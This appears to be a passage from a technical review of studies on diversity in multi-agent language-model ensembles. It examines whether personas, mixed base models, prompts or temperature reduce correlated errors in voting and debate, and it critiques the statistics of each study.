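Yang and colleagues used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, science, formal logic, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. Groups of two to sixteen agents either voted once or debated for four rounds before settling on an answer. In the simplest groups, every agent had the same model and prompt. Other groups gave each agent its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, or mixed the three base models, or did both. Results for single-model groups are averages over the three models.

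| What varied in the group | Best vote accuracy at any group size | Fewest agents that matched sixteen identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 16 |
| Personas | 66.0% | 8 |
| Base models | 71.5% | 4 |
| Both | 76.9% | 2 |

Groups that varied in both ways were by far the most accurate. Personas alone raised the best accuracy by only half a point. Identical agents scored 65.5% at some smaller group size and 65.3% at sixteen. They didn't need sixteen agents either, so the saving from sixteen agents to eight is smaller than it looks.

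Across configurations, K* had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy and accounted for about 16% of its variation. A test that shuffled the accuracy figures 1,000 times showed that chance alone was very unlikely to produce this correlation. With a second embedding model, the correlation was 0.23 and K* accounted for about 5% of the variation, although both embedding models ranked the settings by response diversity in mostly the same order.

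Yang and colleagues also checked whether K* adds anything to what a developer already knows about a group. The number of agents and the type of configuration explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, and adding K* raised this to 21%. This supports K*, but the baseline leaves out which benchmark the questions came from. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how long and varied the responses are, so part of the improvement could reflect differences between benchmarks rather than between groups of agents.

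### Personas against different models on one benchmark

Results for the science benchmark ARC keep the questions the same across configurations:

| What varied in the group | K*, vote | Accuracy, vote | K*, debate | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.201 | 81.3% | 1.197 | 81.6% |
| Personas | 1.349 | 81.5% | 1.348 | 81.0% |
| Base models | 1.245 | 83.8% | 1.246 | 83.3% |
| Both | 1.521 | 87.5% | 1.517 | 85.9% |

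Personas alone raised K* by 0.15, about three times as much as mixing the base models did. Yet they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points in voting and lowered it by 0.7 points in debate, while mixing the models raised it by 2.5 and 1.7 points. A developer who used K* to choose between the two changes would pick the personas and get the less accurate group.

Yang and colleagues describe K* as rising steadily over the four levels, but on ARC it is lower for the groups with different models than for the groups with personas. K* is still highest for the most varied groups, so it can correlate with accuracy overall yet misrank these two kinds of group.

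These differences are not very precise. The detailed ARC percentages are consistent with a test of 126 questions, on which a single accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over several runs reduces this error, but the effect of personas could easily be zero, and the effect of different models is not certain from this benchmark alone. The averages over all the benchmarks show a larger gap in the same direction.

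Yang and colleagues explain the poor result for personas in debate by splitting K* into the diversity of the right responses and the diversity of the wrong ones. In voting on ARC, the two scores were:

| What varied in the group | Among right responses | Among wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.183 | 1.173 |
| Personas | 1.318 | 1.222 |
| Base models | 1.223 | 1.161 |
| Both | 1.484 | 1.297 |

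They think diversity helps when the correct responses differ from one another, because several lines of reasoning then support the right answer. When they added the score for diversity among correct responses to the regression instead of K*, the share of variation explained rose to 39%. Also adding the score for wrong responses made almost no difference.

The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score partly counts the right answers it is supposed to predict. It needs an answer key, and like any order-1 Vendi score, it rises with the number of responses. It also puts the two methods compared above in the wrong order. Personas raised the diversity of right responses by 0.135 and mixed models by 0.040, but the mixed models were more accurate.

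Yang and colleagues also report that K* predicts accuracy better on reasoning tasks, such as ARC, than on tasks that mostly require knowledge, such as the common-sense test WinoGrande. They advise developers to invest less in diversity for knowledge tasks. But in groups with mixed base models, personas raised vote accuracy by 9 to 15 points on WinoGrande, where K* was a weak guide. This average gain was larger than on any other benchmark.

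### Where personas raised accuracy

Personas helped much more in groups that already mixed base models. On ARC, they raised vote accuracy by 3.7 points in mixed groups, from 83.8% to 87.5%, compared with 0.2 points when the agents shared a model. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gain in mixed groups was between 4.4 and 8.6 points in voting, depending on the number of agents, and between 3.3 and 6.6 points in debate. Yang and colleagues' main results for personas come from these mixed groups, so developers who run every agent on one model should not expect gains of that size.

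Formal logic is an exception, because personas helped there even when all the agents ran on one model. They raised vote accuracy by 6 to 12 points for Qwen agents at every group size, and by 10 to 12 points for Llama agents in groups of four or more. Mistral agents gained little, with changes between −0.8 and +4.8 points.

These gains need not come from more independent errors. Telling an agent to be a careful logician might make it better at logic, so every agent could improve while the overlap in their errors stayed the same. A vote among several agents that all use the best single persona would help separate the two explanations.

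Some of the gain may come from formatting. Two agents on the commercial model gpt-5-mini scored 0% in the formal logic vote without personas and 35.7% with them. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the software could not find an answer in most responses, and that the persona prompts happened to fix this.

### Eleven trios of personas

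In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested whether personas that differ more lead to answers that differ more. They used 23 open-weight models of 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters and chose from 50 deliberately strange personas, including a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a dread pirate captain and a Zen master who communicates only in riddles.

Fifty personas form 19,600 possible trios. For each model, Ferreira and colleagues ranked all of the trios by how different the personas looked to that model. They took the model's own internal representation of each persona description as its embedding, put the cosine similarities in a matrix and calculated the determinant, which is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. If three personas all have a similarity of s to one another, the determinant is

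(1 − s)²(1 + 2s).

A trio's diversity score is 0 when its personas are identical, about 0.03 when every pair of persona embeddings has a cosine similarity s of 0.9, 0.5 when s is 0.5, and 1 when the embeddings are at right angles. The experiment used eleven trios per model, chosen from the ranking to range from the most alike to the most different. Each trio debated 100 questions per task for three rounds.

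Trios with more different personas did not disagree more often. For each of 92 combinations of model and task, Ferreira and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between how different a trio's personas were and how often its members disagreed in the first round, before they saw one another's answers. The average correlation was −0.01, so there was no general tendency, although the average could hide increases for some models and decreases for others.

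Accuracy after the debate stayed flat or rose slightly as the personas became more different. On the academic knowledge test MMLU, the most different trio scored 2.9 points higher than the most similar one. Using personas at all had a larger effect. Compared with a debate without personas, the most similar trios lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on MMLU, 4.3 on school mathematics and 7.3 on common-sense questions. The most different trios recovered only part of this loss.

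Ferreira and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to make the same mistakes when their personas are similar than when they are different. They measured disagreement and accuracy, not error correlation, and the disagreement result gives this explanation little support. If two agents each have accuracy p and the correlation between their errors is φ, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right is 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ). At an accuracy of 75%, a fall in φ from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise that share from 11% to 19%, and disagreement would probably rise with it. A much smaller fall in φ could have gone unnoticed.

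The determinant measures differences among the persona prompts, not among the agents' responses. The trios with the most different prompts may have written very different texts while giving the same answers, or they may have written very similar texts. The experiment therefore tests the common shortcut of choosing personas whose descriptions lie far apart in embedding space, rather than testing a text score directly. The shortcut failed to increase disagreement.

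Less outlandish personas might work better. Larger models might too, since the more capable models in the study lost less accuracy from personas. Effects on individual models could also be large in either direction. In arithmetic, the most different trio lowered Ministral-3-8B's debate accuracy from 96% to 54% and raised Phi-4's from 66% to 93%.

Persona prompts can affect an agent's text much more than its answers. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country and political leaning. The models wrote self-introductions in character and rated 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. With Qwen3-4B, differences between personas explained about half of the variation in the self-introductions' language, the highest share for any model. Yet its moral ratings varied the least. The effective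 number of different ratings, calculated as an order-2 Vendi score with a same-answer kernel, averaged only 1.2 out of a possible 5. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, every persona gave the same rating.

Variation between agents with different personas can also be ordinary sampling noise. The role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her wrote the set of self-introductions that scored as most complex on Xiao and colleagues' measure, but 83% of the variation in its language came from differences among repeated samples of the same persona. A developer who compared only one response per persona might attribute the variation to the personas.

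The moral scenarios and self-introductions have no right answers, so these results do not measure errors. The narrow range of ratings is also not universal, since CoSER-Llama-8B, another role-play model, used an effective 4.3 of the five ratings.

### Different methods instead of different characters

A prompt that gives an agent a method seems more likely to change its conclusion than one that gives it a character. Nitarach tried method prompts in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems and a five-hour limit. gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times, and a weighted vote picked the answer. In addition to the original step-by-step prompt, Nitarach wrote prompts that told the model to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and recall standard techniques.

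| Original | Small cases | Backwards | Classify | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 36 |

These scores are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more prompt diversity gives worse results. Each mix has only one score. The original prompt alone scored from 34 to 42 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so both 38 and 40 would be ordinary results for it.

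The new prompts also scored lower than the original when used alone, which makes mixing look less effective than it is. The four prompts' separate scores average 37.8, and the equal mix scored 38. For the other two mixes, averages weighted by the number of attempts are 38.6 and 38.2, and both mixes scored 40. Mixing may have helped slightly, enough to make up for the weaker prompts, or it may have had no effect.

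Nitarach argues that high-temperature sampling had already made the errors independent. The evidence is the correlation estimate that depends only on the number of attempts, so the experiment provides information about scores but not about error correlation. A result at a temperature of 0.5 also counts against a large benefit from varied prompts. Repeated attempts should be more alike at that temperature, so varied prompts should help most, but the equal mix scored 36 and the original prompt scored 38. Each has only one score.

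The strongest evidence for varying the prompts given to one model comes from proof checking. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), twelve prompts, each targeting a different aspect of a proof's correctness, beat the best single prompt repeated twelve times. The comparison used Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B and averaged results over several datasets. It favored the repeated prompt, because the researchers chose that prompt's voting threshold after seeing which one worked best. A single long prompt combining all twelve performed about as well as a basic prompt.

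*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* attributes the gain to less correlated votes, though it compares only accuracy and consistency. The explanation is plausible for proof verification because a proof can fail in many separate ways, so an agent that looks for gaps in the logic and an agent that checks the calculations may catch different faults. An olympiad answer, however, is a single number, and two methods that rely on the same false step will reach the same wrong number.

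### Varying the temperature

Ferreira and colleagues also tested temperature without debate or personas. They took votes over 9, 15 or 21 samples from one model, with temperatures either all set to 1.0 or spread between 0.5 and 1.0. Average accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 points lower with the spread, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This is a mild test because samples at a fixed temperature also varied at random.

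In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how much errors overlap between samples from the same model. They had 28 models accept or reject items in four tasks, such as deciding whether evidence supports a claim or whether a program is correct. Each model judged every item three times at temperature 0.7. The error correlation between samples from the same model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, compared with about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. A majority vote over three samples from one model did almost no better than a single sample.

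These correlations are not values of φ, and they tend to be higher. Li and Hai use the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each agent has a hidden, continuous score for every item and makes an error when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores. If both agents are wrong half the time, then

φ = (2/π) × arcsin(tetrachoric correlation).

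A tetrachoric correlation of 0.84 then corresponds to a φ of about 0.63. The estimates also exclude models that accepted or rejected nearly everything, because the method does not work for them.

Repeated samples probably overlap less on tasks with many possible answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested thirty Qwen2.5-7B agents that revised their answers without seeing one another's. The effective number of different answers per question was 6.1 on school mathematics and 1.2 on MMLU.

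### Error correlations between personas

*The Chameleon's Limit* and the accuracy studies do not show whether giving agents separate personas makes their errors more independent. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) measured this directly in groups of medical-diagnosis agents, using pairs with the same persona for comparison. It calculated the ordinary correlation between two agents' errors across cases, which equals φ when each diagnosis is scored as either right or wrong. The last column below applies the effective-votes formula to five agents on Qwen-2.5-32B.

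| Persona | Temperature | Pairs of agents | Error correlation | Effective votes of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 7 | 0.690 | 1.33 |
| Same | Different | 63 | 0.677 | 1.35 |
| Different | Same | 18 | 0.648 | 1.39 |
| Different | Different | 8 | 0.652 | 1.39 |

Giving agents different personas lowered the correlation by about 0.04, which would be worth 0.06 of a vote in a group of five. This small effect is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the same persona (0.645 to 0.737) and different personas (0.633 to 0.662) overlap. A second model, Gemma-4, showed a similar change, from 0.667 to 0.644. Varying the temperature had less effect than varying the persona, and varying both lowered the correlation no further than varying the persona alone.

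In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three agents more distinct jobs. All of them ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and judged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and missing support, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked whether the evidence covered every name, quantity and relation in the claim. Ji calculated φ for each pair of agents on six datasets. The last column gives the effective votes, calculated from the average of the three correlations.

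| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective votes of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1.07 |
| HaluEval | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 1.11 |
| RAGTruth | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 1.27 |
| VitaminC | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 | 1.31 |
| SciFact | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 | 1.37 |
| WiCE | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 | 1.44 |

The skeptic's errors differed clearly from the advocate's on WiCE, which uses claims from Wikipedia, and on SciFact, which uses scientific claims. So a persona can change which questions an agent gets wrong, at least when it changes the standard for accepting a claim. The advocate and the expert made similar errors on every dataset, even though their prompts describe different jobs.

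These figures don't show how much the personas lowered the correlation, because Ji doesn't include a comparison with three agents that share a prompt. Ji also doesn't specify whether the errors come from before or after the agents read one another's arguments. The timing could matter a great deal, because Batra and colleagues found that after twelve rounds, three debating agents had only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, while agents that revised their answers alone had 1.70 to 2.10.

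The Composed dataset shows how a shared bias can produce a high φ. Each item joins four claims and should be accepted only if the evidence supports all four. The panel accepted only about 4% of the items it should have accepted. If all three agents reject nearly everything, they make nearly all the same mistakes.

Opposite biases can produce a low φ without adding any information. Suppose half of the claims in a set have support, and the skeptic rejects every claim while the advocate accepts every claim. Each is right half the time and they never err together, so their φ is −1. But in a vote of three, their votes cancel and the domain expert decides every case. Opposite biases could partly explain the separation on WiCE and SciFact, since the skeptic's prompt favours rejection and the advocate's favours acceptance.

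The results also show no sign that the separation made the panel more accurate. The panel scored 80.9% on WiCE and 76.9% on SciFact, compared with 82.8% and 81.3% for a single agent. The difference on WiCE was not statistically significant, and the single agent ran on another model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the panel. Still, one would expect this result from the voting rule, because an advocate and an expert that usually agree can outvote the skeptic.

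Across 3,000 written justifications, Ji also found a correlation of −0.21 between an embedding-based measure of new content and the agents' correctness. Ji attributes this to agents bringing in new material more often on difficult claims. A developer who rewarded new content would therefore be rewarding a weak sign of error.

Finally, Ji used an automatic method to produce seven rewrites of the original set of persona prompts. The best rewrite answered 71 of 120 test items correctly, compared with 64 for the original. On all seven additional items, the original panel had abstained and the new one chose the correct label. No other version, including the original, solved any of the 49 items that the best one missed, so combining them by any kind of vote could not have raised the score.

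## Different models and independently written programs

Mixing base models changes what the agents know as well as how they write. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy far more than assigning personas did. But different models still share many errors, and the differences between their texts are only weak evidence of which errors they share.

### The same wrong answer from different models

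*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

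Unlike φ, this rate depends on which wrong answers the models give. Two models could each miss 20% of questions independently, so that φ is 0, and still choose the same wrong option on most of the 4% that both miss.

Random picking is a low baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also look like shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models on 46 graduate-level science questions. On one question, the key lists B and all four models answer D, so the key may be wrong. But the models also shared wrong answers that each gave consistently across its own samples, so asking the same model again would seldom have exposed the error. With so few questions, this result is only suggestive.

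Company names are an imperfect guide to which models share errors. In a regression on the HELM data, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two points. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company adds about seven points and a shared base architecture about eight. One HELM pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. Comparing the two models' texts might have revealed a relationship that was not apparent from their names.

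### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli's panel had nine judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, but was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72%.

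All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so a developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would have accepted those errors. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 91% of them.

Kohli found similar results on the same task with sentences from another collection, and on two other tasks: choosing the better explanation of a short story and choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

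| Task | Effective votes of nine judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Chatbot responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first collection, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Judges can vary their wording far more in step-by-step reasoning than in a one-word label, so this change could raise a text diversity score while making the errors more alike.

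The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.60. The average φ was only about 0.05 higher for same-company pairs than for other pairs.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators behind the answer key disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges also shared a bias toward calling two sentences contradictory, which accounted for about half of the wrong labels on items that all nine missed.

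Forecasting errors can overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective votes, the three models amount to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Surprising events probably explain some of this correlation, since an outcome nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Human forecasters face surprises too, but the study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among them, though possibly on different questions.

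### Chat responses and shared wrong answers

These studies measured errors but did not score the models' texts. Tieman and Markou measured errors and scored texts, in the most direct test so far of whether models that write differently also make different mistakes.

They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 responses. To compare two models, they embedded the responses with MiniLM and, for each prompt, averaged the cosine similarity between one model's responses and the other's. The pair's semantic distance is one minus the average over all prompts. This distance is similar to embedding dispersion, but it is measured between two models instead of within one group of texts.

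The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, including school mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The text distances did not use these answers, so a link between text distances and benchmark answers could come only from lasting differences between models. Unusual reasoning on a single question could not affect both measurements.

Each model answered every benchmark question five times, so any two models have 25 pairs of answers to each question. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, Tieman and Markou calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They compared this share with the rate expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to those questions coincide. This is a stricter standard than assuming that models pick wrong options at random, because it accounts for some wrong options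 being chosen more often than others.

A model's ability can create or hide a link between text and errors, so Tieman and Markou controlled for it. For each pair of models, they predicted each ranking from the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what remained. A negative partial correlation means that pairs whose texts differ more tend to share fewer wrong answers.

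For semantic distance, the partial correlation averaged −0.019 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.108 to +0.070. Pairs of models whose chat responses differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs of similar ability.

Some of this is explained by a weak embedding model, MiniLM, which reads only the first 256 tokens of a response. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Qwen3-Embedding-8B read nearly every response in full, and they gave partial correlations of −0.093 and −0.106, with intervals that exclude zero. With these two models, semantic distance has a detectable link with shared errors, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the adjusted rankings.

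The link between similar responses and shared errors looks much stronger without the adjustment for ability. Tieman and Markou scored shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the chance rate and 1 is complete agreement. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the average score fell from 0.177 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar responses to 0.092 for the fifth with the least similar. With MiniLM, it hardly changed, from 0.141 to 0.139.

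### A distance based on compression

Tieman and Markou also tested a distance that uses no embedding. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns it has already met. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The normalised compression distance is

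(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose one response compresses to 300 bytes and another to 400. If they share no patterns, they compress together to 700 bytes, and the distance is (700 − 300)/400 = 1. If shared patterns reduce that total to 550 bytes, the distance is 0.625.

This distance also depends on the length of the responses and the characters they contain. To measure this influence, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every response twenty times and recalculated the distances. A shuffled response has the same length and the same bytes (the computer's codes for characters or parts of characters) as the original, but no words or sentences. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line that predicts the distance between two models' real responses from the distance between their shuffled ones. A pair's compression score is the real distance minus the predicted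 distance, averaged over the prompts. A positive score means that the responses differ more in the order of their contents than their length and characters would predict.

For example, two pairs of models had almost the same unadjusted distance, 0.675 and 0.678, but one pair had a compression score of −0.047 and the other +0.013. In the sample responses shown, the pair with the negative score wrote closely matching one-line titles, while the other pair expressed a similar meaning but elaborated on it differently.

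Without the shuffling step, the result would have pointed the other way:

| Text measure | Held fixed | Partial correlation with shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance (MiniLM) | Ability | −0.019 |
| Compression distance, unadjusted | Ability | +0.101 |
| Compression distance between shuffled responses | Ability | +0.150 |
| Compression score | Ability | −0.148 |
| Compression score | Ability and semantic distance | −0.216 |
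| Semantic distance (MiniLM) | Ability and compression score | +0.160 |

Models whose texts differed more, as measured by the unadjusted distance, shared slightly more wrong answers. Tieman and Markou suggest that vocabulary and formatting are conventions unrelated to how a model solves problems. That would explain why differences in length and characters fail to predict independent errors, but not why they are associated with more shared errors.

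The main correlation, −0.216, has a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions (−0.452), and close to zero on the school mathematics test GSM8K (−0.031) and on TruthfulQA (−0.043). A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the adjusted rankings, so many pairs with high compression scores still share a lot of errors.

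The compression score and semantic distance have a rank correlation of 0.789, so each accounts for about 62% of the variation in the other's ranking. The +0.160 in the last row of the table describes only the remaining 38% of semantic distance, so it does not mean that models whose texts differ in meaning generally share more errors. With the two stronger embedding models, the figure drops to +0.054 and +0.024.

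Stronger embeddings also reduce the compression score's advantage. Its partial correlation weakens from −0.216 to −0.128 when semantic distance is measured with text-embedding-3-small, and to −0.106 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The correlation also depends on the compressor. The main results use PPMd, which predicts each byte from those before it. With gzip and only ability held fixed, the correlation is −0.052, and its interval includes zero.

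An analysis that removes each model's typical distance from all the others is more robust. When Tieman and Markou did this for both texts and errors, the partial correlation was between −0.21 and −0.28 for every compressor and embedding model they tried. This is good evidence that text alone can carry some information about which models share errors.

However, the information came from about 5,000 responses per model. Developers who score a handful of agents' answers to one question have far less text, and differences in that text reflect both lasting differences between the models and chance variation in that set of answers. Nearly all of the 703 pairs also combined different models, so the link may not hold among personas running on the same model.

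### Choosing five models by their texts

A weak correlation can still help someone choose a few models from many. Tieman and Markou calculated a Vendi score for each of the 501,942 possible groups of five models. Their kernel treats two models as similar if they have similar compression scores with all the other models. They compared the 200 groups with the highest Vendi scores to random groups of similar ability. A group answered a question if at least three members agreed, and otherwise gave no answer.

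| Outcome per 100 questions | Groups chosen by compression score | Groups of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Right answer | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The chosen groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, a reduction of 1.26 per 100 questions (95% interval 0.35 to 2.17). Wrong answers fell on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 4.3 per 100, but the chosen groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there because they failed to reach a majority more often. On the other nine benchmarks, the average reduction was 0.9 per 100.

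Choosing groups by semantic distance also helped a little, removing 0.48 wrong answers per 100 with MiniLM, 0.45 with text-embedding-3-small and 0.26 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Distances from Qwen3-Embedding-8B correlated most strongly with shared errors among pairs but improved votes the least, so a stronger correlation for pairs did not guarantee a better choice of groups. Tieman and Markou attribute the benefit to what semantic distance shares with the compression score. When they compared only groups with similar compression scores, choosing by semantic distance removed 0.29 wrong answers per 100, and the interval included zero.

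The Vendi scores are useful here only for ranking groups scored with the same kernel. The 200 chosen groups all scored at least 2.07 with the compression kernel, while the 200 highest scores with the MiniLM kernel went as low as 1.02.

The main advantage of choosing models this way is that developers don't need an answer key. If they have one, a single good model may serve them better. On average, the most accurate model in each chosen group answered 84.7% of questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for the majority vote. Some of the vote's losses came from questions left unanswered because no answer had a majority, but accepting the most common answer even without a majority raised accuracy only to 78.1%.

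### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs return. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if the programs fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as more are added. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in 1986 and found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake caused most of the shared failures. Programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way.

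Language models make the extra programs easy to produce, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether models' programs fail independently. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used a plain prompt, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on a larger set of tests.

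CodeBLEU, an extension of BLEU, measures the similarity of two programs' text, giving 80% of the weight to grammatical structure and the way data moves through the program. By this measure, two C++ programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. Changing the prompt lowered similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, even though one prompt called for something unconventional.

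Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both programs failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail four of ten tests should share 1.6. They divided the difference between the observed and expected numbers by its standard deviation, which is 0.8 in this example. If the programs fail the same four tests, the result is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3.

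This statistic equals φ multiplied by √(T − 1), with φ calculated over the tests of one problem. Each problem had ten ordinary tests, so the statistic is three times φ. Its average over all pairs of programs was 2.04, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.68. Some of this correlation exists because some tests are harder than others, but shared failures reduce the benefit of a vote whatever their cause.

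The statistic rises to 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, mostly because the edge-case test set is larger. The statistic grows with the number of tests, and there were about 21 edge-case tests per problem. With that many tests, a φ of 0.68 would give about 3.0. Nogueira and colleagues instead conclude from the increase that failures overlap more on edge cases.

The five programming languages offer a striking example of different text with shared failures. A Python program and a Java program have few lines in common even if they use the same method. Yet the failure statistic averaged 1.88 for such pairs, not far below the 2.34 for two Python programs. In terms of φ, these are about 0.63 and 0.78. Python programs also had the lowest CodeBLEU similarity to one another, 0.41 compared with between 0.53 and 0.58 for Java, C and C++, but their failures overlapped more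 than those of programs in any other single language. (CodeBLEU values from different languages are only roughly comparable.)

Programs from different models, by contrast, had less similar text and shared fewer failures than programs from the same model. The stronger models also tended to differ more from other models in both text and failures. A text score could therefore help a developer notice that several programs probably come from one model, but these averages do not show that it could identify which pair of programs from different models has the most independent failures.

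Nogueira and colleagues then simulated votes among three or five programs. They counted a system as reliable on a problem if more than half of its programs passed each test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They also calculated how much reliability would have improved if failures had been independent, and the table gives the share of that improvement that voting achieved.

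| What the programs had in common | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% | 42% |
| At least two prompts | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models made a clear difference, but mixing prompts made very little. Programs from the least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, had a failure statistic of 0.80, or a φ of about 0.27. Voting among three programs from these two models achieved 59% of the improvement that independent errors would give, and voting among five achieved 69%.

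Even so, no combination of two models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS reached 0.98 on its own and 0.97 in the best combination. The simulation may understate how reliable voting can be. A system that compares outputs could choose the right one even when fewer than half of the programs are correct, provided the failed programs give different wrong outputs.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had made the same mistake. The task was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of checking where the values were. Differences in their code determined which tests exposed the mistake. Voting among the programs could still help on those tests, because the programs failed different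 ones, but it would fail on an input that exposed the mistake in every program.

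## Measuring answers and errors directly

Running programs on test inputs reveals shared failures that comparing their code can miss. Similarly, developers can extract the conclusion from each agent's answer, ignore the wording, and check the conclusion against an answer key if they have one. Some useful measures need only the conclusions, but the most informative ones also need the key.

### Counting conclusions

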